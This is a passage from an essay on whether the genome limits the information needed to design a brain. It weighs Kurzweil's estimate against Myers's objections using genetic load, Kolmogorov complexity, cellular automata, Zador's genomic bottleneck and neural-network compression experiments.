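Suppose that one in ten mutations in functional DNA is harmful. If 80% of the genome were functional, *U* would be 5.6, and each couple would need about 540 children. At 25% they would need between 11 and 12, and at 8% between three and four. The ceiling depends on the one-in-ten figure, which nobody knows precisely, and on the assumption that harmful mutations act independently. If selection mostly removes people who carry unusually many of them, each death eliminates several at once and the population can tolerate more. So 25% is not a hard limit, but 80% would be believable only under very different assumptions.

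| Measure | Share of genome | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 100% | 775 MB |
| Best lossless compression | 100% | 539 MB |
| Biochemically active, by ENCODE's tests | about 80% | 620 MB |
| Graur's ceiling | 25% | 194 MB |
| Some constraint, 240 mammals | about 13% | about 100 MB |
| Constraint extrapolated to present-day humans | 8.2% | 55 to 72 MB |
| Strongest constraint at single bases | 3.5% | 25 MB |

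All but the lossless figure count 2 bits per base.

### Giant genomes

Biologists find that genome size bears little relation to how complicated an organism is, as we would expect if most human DNA is not functional. The South American lungfish has about 91 billion base pairs, roughly thirty times as many as a human. The loblolly pine, which has no brain, has 22.5 billion. Such genomes are large mainly because transposable elements have accumulated in them. Some pufferfish have only about 400 million base pairs, or 100 MB, which is enough to build a vertebrate with eyes, muscles and a brain, though not a human brain.

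Lossless compression does not remove the problem. Silva and colleagues' program compressed the Norway spruce genome to 1.71 gigabytes, three times the size of the compressed human genome. It compressed the human, chimpanzee and gorilla genomes to similar sizes (561, 552 and 539 MB), although a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The raw size of a genome is an upper limit on how much design the DNA can contain. The lungfish shows that nobody should read the raw size as an estimate, because the limit can be very loose. A loose limit can still be correct, though, so we can still learn something about an organism's design from the size of its genome.

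### The brain's share

Whether Kurzweil's half is too much or too little depends on what counts as being for the brain.

Most human genes are active in the brain at some stage of life, but only a minority are much more active there than elsewhere. The brain's design therefore accounts for most of the functional genome if it includes every gene the brain uses, but much less than half if it includes only genes specific to the brain. In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil said that "only a few genes" control the cerebellum. That may fairly describe the genes that distinguish the cerebellum from other brain regions, but a working cerebellum needs thousands of genes.

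It seems reasonable to leave the genes for general cell maintenance out of an estimate for AI, but the genes that the brain shares with other organs can't all be left out. *PAX6*, for example, helps to form the eyes, parts of the brain and the pancreas. Excluding it would omit information that the brain's design needs, while counting all of its effects would include information for building the pancreas.

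The regulatory DNA that turns a gene on in one tissue and not in another is a better candidate for brain-specific information. There is plenty of it to consider. Protein-coding regions are only about 2% of the genome, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues note in *GeneZip*, so if about 8% is functional, roughly three-quarters of the functional sequence lies outside them. But regulatory elements can also work in several tissues, and nobody has a complete list of which ones affect the brain's wiring. The defensible course is to drop the fraction altogether and use the entire functional genome, about 62 MB, as the upper estimate of what DNA contributes to the brain. (A fertilised egg also inherits some information outside its DNA, which this leaves out.)

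### From bytes to lines of code

At Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line, 62 MB corresponds to 2.5 million lines of code and Graur's ceiling to nearly 8 million. Source code compresses better than functional DNA, and adjusting for this multiplies both figures by about four, to 10 million and 31 million lines. Software companies routinely manage codebases of these sizes.

A byte of DNA doesn't equal any fixed amount of source code, because the two are written for different decoders. RHEB, the protein in Myers's example, has 184 amino acids. Each takes three bases to encode, for a total of 552 bases, or 138 bytes. From those 138 bytes, a cell makes a chain of amino acids, and the laws of physics cause it to fold into the right shape and react with the right partners. A program that had to calculate the folding would be far longer.

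For other tasks, code needs less information than DNA. One short line of code multiplies two ten-digit numbers without error, because the processor already contains the circuits for arithmetic. Growing a network of neurons that does this as reliably might take a great deal of DNA, and no human is born with one. A line of code can also call on a library of thousands of other lines that the programmer never sees. Kurzweil's favourite comparison, with Microsoft Word, has the same weakness, because Word needs an operating system that its size does not include.

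The conversion is therefore useful only for very large differences, such as the one between millions of lines and the trillions that Kurzweil was arguing against. For 62 MB of functional DNA to equal even one trillion lines, each byte of DNA would have to replace an average of about 400,000 bytes of software across everything the genome contributes to the brain.

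## The biologists' objection: development builds the brain

Myers denied that the genome contains a design for a brain, so he could have accepted 62 MB of functional DNA, or even Kurzweil's 25 MB for the brain, and still rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. He did not object to the idea of an artificial brain, because he regarded the brain as a kind of computer. In his two posts of August 2010, he argued that the genome holds tools rather than a plan, that growing cells add information the DNA lacks, that a protein's function cannot be read from its sequence, and that we learn nothing about the software a machine will run by measuring the machine.

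### Tools and conditional logic

Myers described the genome as "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". The tools are mostly proteins, and the conditional logic is gene regulation. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) gives a simple example from the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the proteins for digesting lactose only if lactose is present and glucose is absent. Most gene regulation is less clear-cut. Regulators turn genes up or down by degrees, with much random fluctuation, and an embryo uses the same regulator for different jobs in different places.

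No stretch of DNA depicts the cerebellum, just as no line of a weather simulation depicts a storm. Like the genome Myers describes, a computer program consists of ready-made functions and conditions that determine when they are used. Myers's description rules out a blueprint, where each part of the plan matches a part of the building, but it leaves open whether the length of the genome limits the design of what grows from it.

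Myers also wrote that the genome is the data, while the program is the organism's development, which arises as regulatory DNA interacts with its environment. Calling the genome data instead of a program doesn't change its length. A file of Python code, for example, is a program, but it is also data that the interpreter reads. The open question is how much brain-specific information the decoder adds.

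### Instructions and descriptions

This dispute is older than the discovery of DNA's structure. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called the chromosomes "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". In a 1994 interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said that Schrödinger was wrong, because chromosomes contain a description of the means to build an organism but not the means themselves. Brenner credited the mathematician John von Neumann with making this distinction clear.

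Von Neumann did so in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, on how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined a reservoir of spare parts. One machine, A, builds whatever an instruction describes. Another, B, copies instructions. A controller, C, has A build the new machine and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy inside the new machine. If the instruction describes A, B and C themselves, the assembly reproduces. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene, but said that a real gene is probably not a complete description of what it helps to build and contains "only general pointers, general cues".

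The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued that because the brain has 10^10 neurons, "we can inherit only the general scheme of the structure of our ...", and chance and experience must supply the rest (quoted in *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*). The physicist Walter Elsasser went much further in *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958). He could not see how germ cells could store all the information in an adult body, and he proposed that living things also obey "biotonic" laws, which nobody could derive from physics.

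Michael Apter and Lewis Wolpert answered this line of reasoning in 1965. They argued that an egg needs instructions for making an adult, not a description of one, and that the instructions can be much simpler. Wolpert later gave the example of origami, in which a few folds can make a paper bird whose final shape is hard to describe in detail. If Apter and Wolpert were right, the gap between egg and adult is no reason to look for new laws of nature.

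Some neuroscientists now apply the same distinction to the brain. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) starts from the gap between the genome and a full list of the brain's connections, and concludes that the information needed to describe a structure is a poor guide to the minimum needed to generate it. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive list of the connections in a mouse brain would take about 10 terabytes. It treats brain growth as decompression, with the capacity of the fertilised egg as the main limit on the information available. On the question of a limit, these researchers agree with Kurzweil rather than Myers.

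Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is a generative model of the organism. They compare it to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into short strings of numbers in a narrow middle layer and trains a decoder to rebuild similar images from them. After training on pictures of horses, the decoder can turn such a string into a picture of a new horse. In their analogy, evolution did the compressing, the DNA sequence is the short string, and the embryo's cells are the decoder. No number in the string stands for a leg or a tail, and the results always vary in detail. Unlike the network, an embryo's cells keep building new decoders as they divide and specialise.

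The analogy supports Kurzweil in one respect, because Mitchell and Cheney call the genome a store of information about the organism's form. But it also shows how his calculation could go wrong. In an artificial network, the decoder is usually far bigger than the string it decodes. A few hundred numbers may be enough to specify a face, but only because millions of trained weights contain what faces have in common. Measuring the string alone would badly underestimate the information required.

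### Does the seed set an upper bound?

In his second post, Myers wrote that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts if later interactions add information to that process. Whether he was right depends on what he meant by complexity.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. In the simplest kind, each row of black and white cells produces the row below it, and the colour of a new cell depends only on the three cells above it. With 1 for black and 0 for white, there are eight possible groups of three, so eight bits make a complete rule. This one is rule 110, because 01101110 is 110 in binary:

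| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern starts with a single black cell, and the next rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. It grows by one cell a row and soon fills with triangles of many sizes, some in regular bands and some in no obvious order. After 1,000 steps it contains about half a million cells, and a plain list of them would take 63,000 bytes.

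The description hardly grows at all. To produce row *n*, a computer needs the eight bits, the starting cell, a short program for applying the rule, and the number *n*. Hence, roughly,

K(row *n*) ≤ log₂ *n* + *c*,

where *c* covers everything except *n* and stays the same for every row. Going from row 1,000 to row 1,000,000 adds ten bits.

Myers was right that a seed sets no useful bound on complexity if complexity means the length of the list. But Kurzweil's argument needed description length, and interactions between cells do not by themselves add to that. Rule 110, for example, works entirely through interactions between neighbours. Interactions add to the description only when something outside it, such as a random event or a signal from the environment, affects how they turn out.

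With the egg and physics as the decoder, and the womb in place of later experience, the inequality for an adult brain becomes, for a newborn,

K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg and physics) + K(womb) + K(chance) + *c*.

Here K(womb) covers everything that reached the fetus from its mother and her surroundings, and *c* is a small allowance for joining the parts. Kurzweil's figure covers only the first term. The bound is valid, but it is useful to him only if the other terms are small or an engineer can do without them.

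### What the egg, the womb and chance contribute

Chance contributes by far the most information to an exact copy of one brain. According to *The Genetics of Brain Wiring*, growing nerve fibres find their way and form synapses using small numbers of molecules, which fluctuate at random. If each of 10^14 synapses depended on a single coin toss, recording the results would take 12.5 terabytes, about 200,000 times the size of the functional genome.

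Building a generic brain doesn't require this record, because any typical set of tosses would produce one. Development also buffers much of the noise, since several overlapping mechanisms guide each choice and one can often make up for another's failure.

*Lost in translation* makes a stronger claim for chance. It points out that as many developing neurons die as survive, and argues that the brain becomes more complex than its genetic specification by starting randomly and then responding to feedback. Selection from random variation does produce order that nobody specified, but the inequality already includes everything this process uses. The random variation counts as chance, outside signals count as part of the womb or later experience, and the genome and egg must supply the rules for which neurons survive.

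The womb supplies oxygen, food, warmth and hormones, all of which a fetus needs and few of which are specific to brains. According to *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith treated physics and the local environment as "channel conditions", which could add noise to development but not information. That is slightly too strong, because in some reptiles the temperature of the nest decides an embryo's sex, so the nest contributes one bit. Still, an incubator that supplied the same conditions to every egg would not take long to describe.

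The material inside an egg is not uniform, and its arrangement affects development. *Information as a Manifestation of Development* describes, for example, how this arrangement fixes the main body axis of a sea urchin larva before development begins, while a second axis emerges later. An egg also contains proteins and RNA from the mother, and its DNA carries epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that affect which genes are active without changing the sequence.

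How much information this amounts to depends on how much of the detail matters. A human egg holds roughly a trillion protein molecules. Listing the type and position of every molecule, at 100 bits per molecule, would take about 12 terabytes, half the size of Kurzweil's trillion lines of code. But the molecules drift constantly, and an embryo that depended on their exact positions would never develop normally. A more reasonable list would give the amount of each gene's product in each region of the egg. With 20,000 genes, 1,000 regions and 10 bits per amount, that list would take 25 MB.

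The most common epigenetic mark, a methyl group, can occur at about 28 million sites in each set of chromosomes. Recording one bit for each site in both sets takes 7 MB, and the embryo erases most of these marks in its first days. Even on these generous assumptions, the egg's contribution is smaller than the 62 MB of functional DNA.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that it is smaller still. He says machinery in the cell or the womb doesn't undermine the argument from genome size, because the genome specifies that machinery too. Mitchell and Cheney similarly argue that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins, and that the parents' genomes directed the marks on its chromosomes. If so, a separate list of the egg's contents would mostly repeat information already in the DNA.

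Nobody has got a genome to build an organism without a working cell to read it. Laboratories can make proteins from single genes in a test tube, but they generally take the ribosomes from living cells. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, presents a similar problem. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. Its source code then describes it completely, but nobody can use that code without already having a working compiler.

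Experiments that move DNA into a foreign cell come closest to testing Byrnes's reply. In May 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had synthesised a bacterial genome of about a million base pairs and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants had the proteins of the species whose genome the team had copied. In 2001, a cow gave birth to a gaur, a wild Asian ox, which researchers had cloned by putting the nucleus of a gaur skin cell into a cow's egg. The calf lived for two days.

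These results show that DNA accounts for most of the difference between closely related species. They cannot show where the features shared by cows and gaurs come from, because the cow's egg may supply all of them. Such transfers between distantly related species usually fail within a few cell divisions, so an egg does not work with just any genome.

At least one trait is also clearly inherited outside DNA. In 1965, Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported that if a *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, has a patch of surface hairs facing the wrong way, its descendants inherit the reversed patch for hundreds of generations, with no change in their genes. Each new patch forms using an old one as a template.

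Byrnes's reply is therefore largely right about where the machinery's design is stored, though the DNA still needs a cell. Kurzweil's argument can allow for the egg, because adding 25 MB for its contents and 7 MB for epigenetic marks still keeps the total for a generic newborn brain below 100 MB. The laws of physics add little length, since physicists can write them in a few pages, though applying them to an embryo would take immense calculation.

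### A processor and its software

Myers also offered an analogy from computing. The number of transistors in an Intel processor does not measure the information needed to create operating systems, Microsoft Word and computer games. Even if a programmer wrote a perfect imitation of the processor, someone would still have to write the game *Halo: Reach*.

The analogy works well for an adult brain, and Kurzweil agreed that his machine would have to learn. But a processor gets its software from people who had its manual, and a fetus gets no such software. Whatever a newborn brain can do came from the genome, the egg, the womb or chance, all of which the inequality already includes. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on how much of a working mind comes from experience after birth.

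Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs about science, thought the environment supplied part of the brain's design. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella replied in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that there is "no such thing as the brain prior to its interaction with the environment". The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception needs two working eyes, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. He also counted the body as part of the brain's environment.

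Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil, though he thought Myers was too harsh. His main objection to Kurzweil was that this interactive process adds information, so the genome constrains the brain's design less than Kurzweil supposed.

That is true of only some interactions. The brain's exchanges with the rest of the body add nothing to the inequality, because the same genome and egg produced both. Exchanges within the brain add nothing either. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, explained in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), that waves of activity sweep through the developing brain and alter its connections before any outside signal reaches it. He called this learning, but considered it part of the genetic program.

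Light and speech come from outside the brain, but needing an input is different from getting a design from it. Almost any ordinary surroundings will give a visual cortex the stimulation it needs, so a recipe would need only the instruction "show it varied scenes." A general instruction would not be enough for a vocabulary, because it would not contain the words. Novella's examples show that a brain cannot mature without experience, but not how many bits of its design come from experience, and he did not offer a figure.

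### What a protein's sequence reveals

Myers had a stronger case when he said that biologists cannot determine a protein's function from its sequence. In 2010 they could not even reliably predict its folded shape.

Programs can now largely predict a protein's shape. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, won a prediction contest in late 2020 in which the organisers withheld the measured shapes of the test proteins. Its typical error was about the width of an atom. By 2022 the company had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

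AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating or explaining how the protein folds into it. It collects versions of the protein from many species and looks for positions that tend to change together, which suggests that they touch in the folded shape. It combines this with patterns learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades. Its predictions are of little use for the many stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

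A protein's function is even harder to predict than its structure. In the case of Myers's example, RHEB, biologists had determined the structure using X-rays in 2005, five years before he wrote. They still needed experiments to discover that RHEB stimulates one group of proteins and inhibits another.

Myers gave a second example, FABP7, a protein of 132 amino acids involved in brain development. Biologists found that in mice, certain cells in the developing brain make the protein only if a regulator can attach to a particular site in the DNA next to its gene. That site is outside the sequence that codes for the protein, so even a perfect prediction of the protein's shape would not reveal it. DeepMind's AlphaGenome, from 2025, addresses this kind of problem by predicting from a stretch of DNA how active the nearby genes will be. It learned from measurements in particular types of cell, and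 can't calculate how an embryo comes to have those cells.

Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, and no program can do so today. But his point is about how hard DNA is to interpret, which doesn't affect the length of the genome.

### Growth without a shortcut

What survives of Myers's objection concerns time. A short description may need an enormous amount of computation to unfold, and description length ignores this completely. In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that takes it into account, which he called logical depth. In slightly simplified form, the depth of an object *x* is

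D_s(*x*) = min { T(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| ≤ K(*x*) + *s* }.

Here U is a standard computer, *p* is a program that makes it produce *x*, |*p*| is the program's length in bits and T(*p*) is its running time. The depth of *x* is the fastest running time among programs that produce *x* and are at most *s* bits longer than the shortest such program. The allowance *s* keeps the depth from depending on a quirk of the shortest program.

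An object is deep if a short program can produce it only by running for a long time, and every fast way of producing it needs a much longer program. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them at once. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program is about as long as the list and only has to print it. A brain could well be deep, because its description is under 100 MB and an embryo has to carry out a lot of chemistry to build a brain from it.

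Protein folding shows how a longer program can take less time to run. The laws of physics are short, and in 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used them to simulate the folding of twelve small proteins atom by atom, but they needed a supercomputer built for the purpose. AlphaFold takes minutes on ordinary hardware, but it has about 93 million learned parameters, which take up roughly 370 MB. That is six times the size of the functional genome, and folding is only one step in the growth of an organism.

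Hiesinger believes that for brains there is no such way round. He also rejects the inference that learning must do everything because a gigabyte is far too little to specify a brain. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he attributed this reasoning to some AI researchers and called it "not a good argument", because a growth process can turn a gigabyte into much more. Rule 110 shows that he is right about that inference, since a short description can produce a long list of connections without any learning.

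Hiesinger's main claim is that nobody could know the result of growth without letting it happen. In the podcast, he gave the example of an apple seed. We know it will become an apple tree only because we have seen other seeds do so, and he regards that as cheating. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, one of his fictional researchers explains that a process can give exactly the same result every time and still be unpredictable, if the only way to find the result is to run the process.

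Rule 110 is his evidence that such processes exist. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. Cook's proof doesn't show that finding row 1,000 from one black cell takes 1,000 steps. But Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting what the rule produces from arbitrary starting rows is as hard as any problem in a very broad class, and most computer scientists take this to mean that no drastic shortcut exists.

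Other rules have a shortcut for predicting the pattern without computing every row. Under rule 90, a new cell is black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Starting from a single black cell, this also produces an intricate pattern, but a quick calculation with the binary digits of a cell's position gives its colour, even in row one million. So an elaborate result does not by itself show that a process is unpredictable. *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* describes automata whose designers first chose the final picture and then trained a rule to grow it. The designers compare this rule to a genome.

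Nobody has shown which of these cases an embryo resembles more. Hiesinger said that rule 110 is too simple to be a good model of brain development. He also described an experiment in which researchers kill half the cells in part of a fly's developing visual system, and the survivors spread out and form a normal structure. A process that corrects such large disturbances probably has some outcomes that one could predict without following every cell.

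Even if there is no shortcut from DNA to a brain, engineers do not have to start from DNA. They can study the billions of brains that already exist, as Kurzweil proposed. That would be ruled out only if the goal were to predict the brain from the genome alone. AlphaFold also relied on known results, since it was trained on the structures of proteins that had already folded.

Hiesinger's claim is more of an obstacle for anyone who wants to evolve a brain-like network by simulating its growth. He explained that they would have to grow a network from an artificial genome, test it, change the genome and start again, with perhaps hundreds of developmental steps each time. This takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training, and by his account it had never produced better results. He still thinks growth is the only known way to produce a mind with the particular character of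 a human one, but he accepts that nobody needs it for recognising faces or playing chess.

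## Wiring rules and inborn abilities

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, calculated in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that a list of the brain's connections could not fit into human DNA. He concluded that evolution must have compressed inborn wiring into short rules, and he called this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He also argued that these rules, more than clever learning methods, account for most of what animals can do.

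### The length of the list

To make the list, one would go through the neurons in order and write down, for each synapse, which neuron receives the signal. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. At 1,000 synapses per neuron there are 10^14 entries, so the list needs

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

or about 460 terabytes. The list is about 600,000 times as long as the genome's 6 × 10^9 bits, and more than seven million times as long as the functional fraction.

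Zador's entries are shorter than Nowinski's 14 bytes because they identify only the receiving neuron, not the terminals. They also omit the strength of each synapse, which Zador expected to add only a few bits because synapses are too noisy for a precise value to matter. In *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, his colleague Alexei Koulakov similarly estimated about 400 terabytes for the cortex alone, assuming 10^10 neurons with 10^4 synapses each.

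The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to hold a complete table of the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with a row and a column for every neuron, and one bit in each cell to show whether the two connect, takes 302², or about 9 × 10^4 bits (11 kilobytes). *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the worm's 10^8 base pairs hold up to 2 × 10^8 bits, enough for more than 2,000 copies of the table. The wiring is also largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, but neither fact shows that the DNA contains such a table.

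The fruit fly is an intermediate case. Its brain has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Naming one neuron takes 17 bits, so a list naming one neuron for each synapse would take up about 106 megabytes. The fly's genome, at about 180 million base pairs, holds 45 megabytes. *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) cites the mismatch between genome and wiring as a reason to look for compressed rules in the fly's brain, but it gives the genome size as about 1 gigabyte, which is close to the size of the human genome. The fly's list is only about twice as long as its genome, and the mismatch becomes overwhelming only in much larger brains.

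### Short rules for long lists

Zador's calculation shows that the human genome does not contain a list of the brain's connections. A brain may need fewer than 10^15 bits of design, because wiring, like the pattern of rule 110, can come from a very short rule.

If 10^11 neurons formed a flat grid and each connected to its four nearest neighbours, a list of the connections would take about 1.5 × 10^13 bits, or about 2,500 times the capacity of the genome. But the rule for making those connections fits in one sentence. Zador gave this example, and remarked that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting.

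A random network is an even clearer case. Suppose that each neuron connects to 1,000 others chosen by chance. The order of the choices doesn't matter, so each entry takes 28 bits instead of 37, but the list for the whole network still takes 2.8 × 10^15 bits, nearly as many as Zador's. Like a record of coin tosses, that particular network almost certainly has no much shorter description. But one sentence is enough to specify the kind of network, so it contains almost no design.

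The amount of design in a real brain therefore depends on how many of its connections have to be the way they are, which can't be determined from the length of the list of connections. Zador's calculation is compatible with Kurzweil's estimate of 25 megabytes and with much lower ones.

Biologists know of several kinds of wiring rule. Shuvaev and colleagues mention proteins on the surface of neurons that allow a growing axon to recognise its partners, columns of cells that repeat across a brain region, and patterns in the visual cortex that can form through simple rules about how activity changes synapses. They doubt that such uniform modules could hold specialised knowledge, such as how to build a web.

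Another of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction is as short as the rule for the grid and specifies a far more capable network, but carrying it out requires an enormous search.

### Too few genes

Two earlier writers drew opposite conclusions from a cruder comparison, between the brain's complexity and the number of genes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in *Human Natures* (2000) that humans have too few genes to account for the brain's complexity, so genes cannot be very important in forming the mind. Simpatico, in a review titled *The Birth of the Mind*, calls this the "gene shortage" view and puts the number of genes at about 30,000. The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus replied to this view in the 2004 book that Simpatico reviews.

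Marcus held that genes are compressed instructions. His example in *What Is Your Question?* (2002) was *pax-6*, which sets off a cascade of about 2,500 genes that builds an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring triggered the gene in a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. The extra eye didn't need its own set of instructions, just as a program can use the same routine twice.

In his 2004 book, Marcus compared the genome to a file under lossy compression and the cell to the program that unpacks it. To illustrate how this saves information, he wrote that an artist needs to remember much less to paint some kind of tree than to paint a particular pine (quoted in *The Birth of the Mind Quotes*, a selection of passages from the book).

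Ehrlich's conclusion follows only if each connection must either have its own entry in the genome or be learned from the environment, but rules and chance can produce connections too. The number of genes is also a poor measure of what a genome can build. Biologists now estimate that humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, about as many as *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

Marcus sometimes claimed too much in the other direction. He suggested that adding a gene might have an exponential effect, because genes work in combination. Thirty-seven genes, each on or off, do have more than 10^11 combinations, enough to give every neuron in the brain its own label. But a label does not determine what a neuron connects to. Each new gene also adds only its own length to the information in the genome, so the number of arrangements the genome can specify in advance does not grow exponentially,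 as the number of possible arrangements does.

Marcus also replied to researchers who credited learning with most of the brain's structure. He argued that the body builds a circulatory system and an eye without outside instruction, so it can build the initial structure of the nervous system the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that genes could not build that structure, but it doesn't show how much of a mind they actually build.

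Ehrlich kept his view. In *Genes, environments & behaviors*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2007) rejected the "widespread notion" that genes somehow program most human behaviour. The claims they disputed included genetic explanations for differences in personality and for why a man in an expensive car is more attractive. Someone could reject all of these claims and still believe that human babies share a lot of inborn wiring.

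### Abilities present at birth

Animals that can do things they have had no chance to learn are better evidence of inborn abilities than a count of genes. Zador pointed to spiders that are ready to hunt when they hatch, colts that walk within hours and rats that avoid the smell of fox urine. A colt has almost no time to practise walking, though it may exercise its legs in the womb.

His best example is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups reared by foster mothers of another species grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, which rules out copying from whoever raises them. Digging may still improve with practice, but any such practice leads the two species to different results.

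Inborn wiring can also determine how an animal learns. Indigo buntings, which migrate at night, use the stars to find north. Marcus described an experiment in which the ecologist Stephen Emlen raised three groups of buntings in a planetarium. The birds that saw no stars later flew in random directions, those that saw the normal sky oriented normally, and those that saw a sky rotating around the star Betelgeuse instead of Polaris behaved as if Betelgeuse marked north. So buntings inherit a way to find the point around which the sky turns, rather than a map of the stars, which would take up a lot of DNA and go out of date as the Earth's axis shifts.

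Honey bees also combine an inborn rule with learning. According to Marcus, bees that have seen the sun only in the morning can still navigate by it in the evening, so they must have an inborn rule for how it moves. But they have to calibrate the rule to their location. When the researcher Max Renner flew a hive from New York to California, the bees' headings were off by 45 degrees, the error expected from a three-hour time difference if the sun's direction changes by 15 degrees an hour.

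Natural selection gives a reason to expect inborn abilities, since an animal that has to learn everything may die first. Shuvaev and colleagues put this into a simple model. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time *t*, then

*p*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*) [1 − δ(1 − *c*(*t*))].

Here *c*(*t*) is the share of the time the animal does the right thing, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much its survival depends on doing so. With δ at 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that is right 10% of the time and does not improve has a 39% chance. In the researchers' simulation, animals with high inborn ability replaced those that relied on learning within several dozen generations.

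The model's design favours inborn ability, because the only advantage of learning in it is catching up. Zador recognised that learning is better when the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Shuvaev and colleagues also noted that their model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long.

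Zador's examples show that some wiring rules can give an animal a great deal of ability, but most involve tasks it must perform soon after birth. They do not show what share of a human mind is inborn. They also do not change Kurzweil's limit, because inborn skills and inborn learning rules have to fit into the same functional genome. They do affect how an engineer would use the information in that genome. Some of it must describe how to flee, mate or digest milk, which a machine could do without. Some may allow animals to learn so quickly, and an engineer who left that part out would have to replace it.

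Zador considered the second kind essential for AI. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, that no machine could build a nest or load a dishwasher, and that simply scaling up existing methods seemed unlikely to help. He was judging the systems of that year, and his claims about language and reasoning were soon outdated, but his argument about animals does not depend on them.

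### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev, Zador, Koulakov and Divyansha Lachi tested whether short rules could produce a network with a specific skill. They used artificial neural networks, in which numbers called weights correspond to synapse strengths. A small network, the g-network, represented the genome and generated the weights of a large one, the p-network.

Their first task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The large network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 units in a middle layer and 10 outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each unit had a label of ten binary digits, which the researchers compared to the presence or absence of ten molecular tags on a neuron. Given the labels of two units, the small network calculated the weight of the connection between them. The researchers could fill in a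 whole layer of the large network by running the small one on every pair.

They used three small networks, one for each of the two layers of connections and one for the middle layer's biases (the baseline values of its units). Together these had 1,973 parameters. The large network had 322 times as many.

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small networks to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
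3. Have the small networks generate a complete set of weights, and use these as the large network's new starting point.
4. Repeat the cycle 500 times.
5. Generate the large network's weights and test it on images it has never seen, with no further training.

The small networks have too few parameters to store every weight, so they have to find regularities. The large network also has to adapt, because any weights the small networks cannot reproduce are lost at the end of each cycle. After enough cycles, the large network should have weights that are useful and easy to compress.

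The untrained network classified 94% of the digits correctly, compared with 98% for a fully trained one and 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, it still classified 79% correctly. Accuracy fell to 10% when the researchers shuffled the generated weights, which kept their values but changed their positions. The ability therefore depended on the arrangement of the weights.

They then tried three harder tasks. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. BeamRider is a video game about shooting down enemy ships, and HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that must move forward as fast as possible.

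| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Performance before training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.37 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | nearly the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

In BeamRider, fewer than a thousand numbers were enough to produce a good player. On CIFAR-10, tighter compression hurt performance more, and at 361-fold compression the untrained network got only 56% right.

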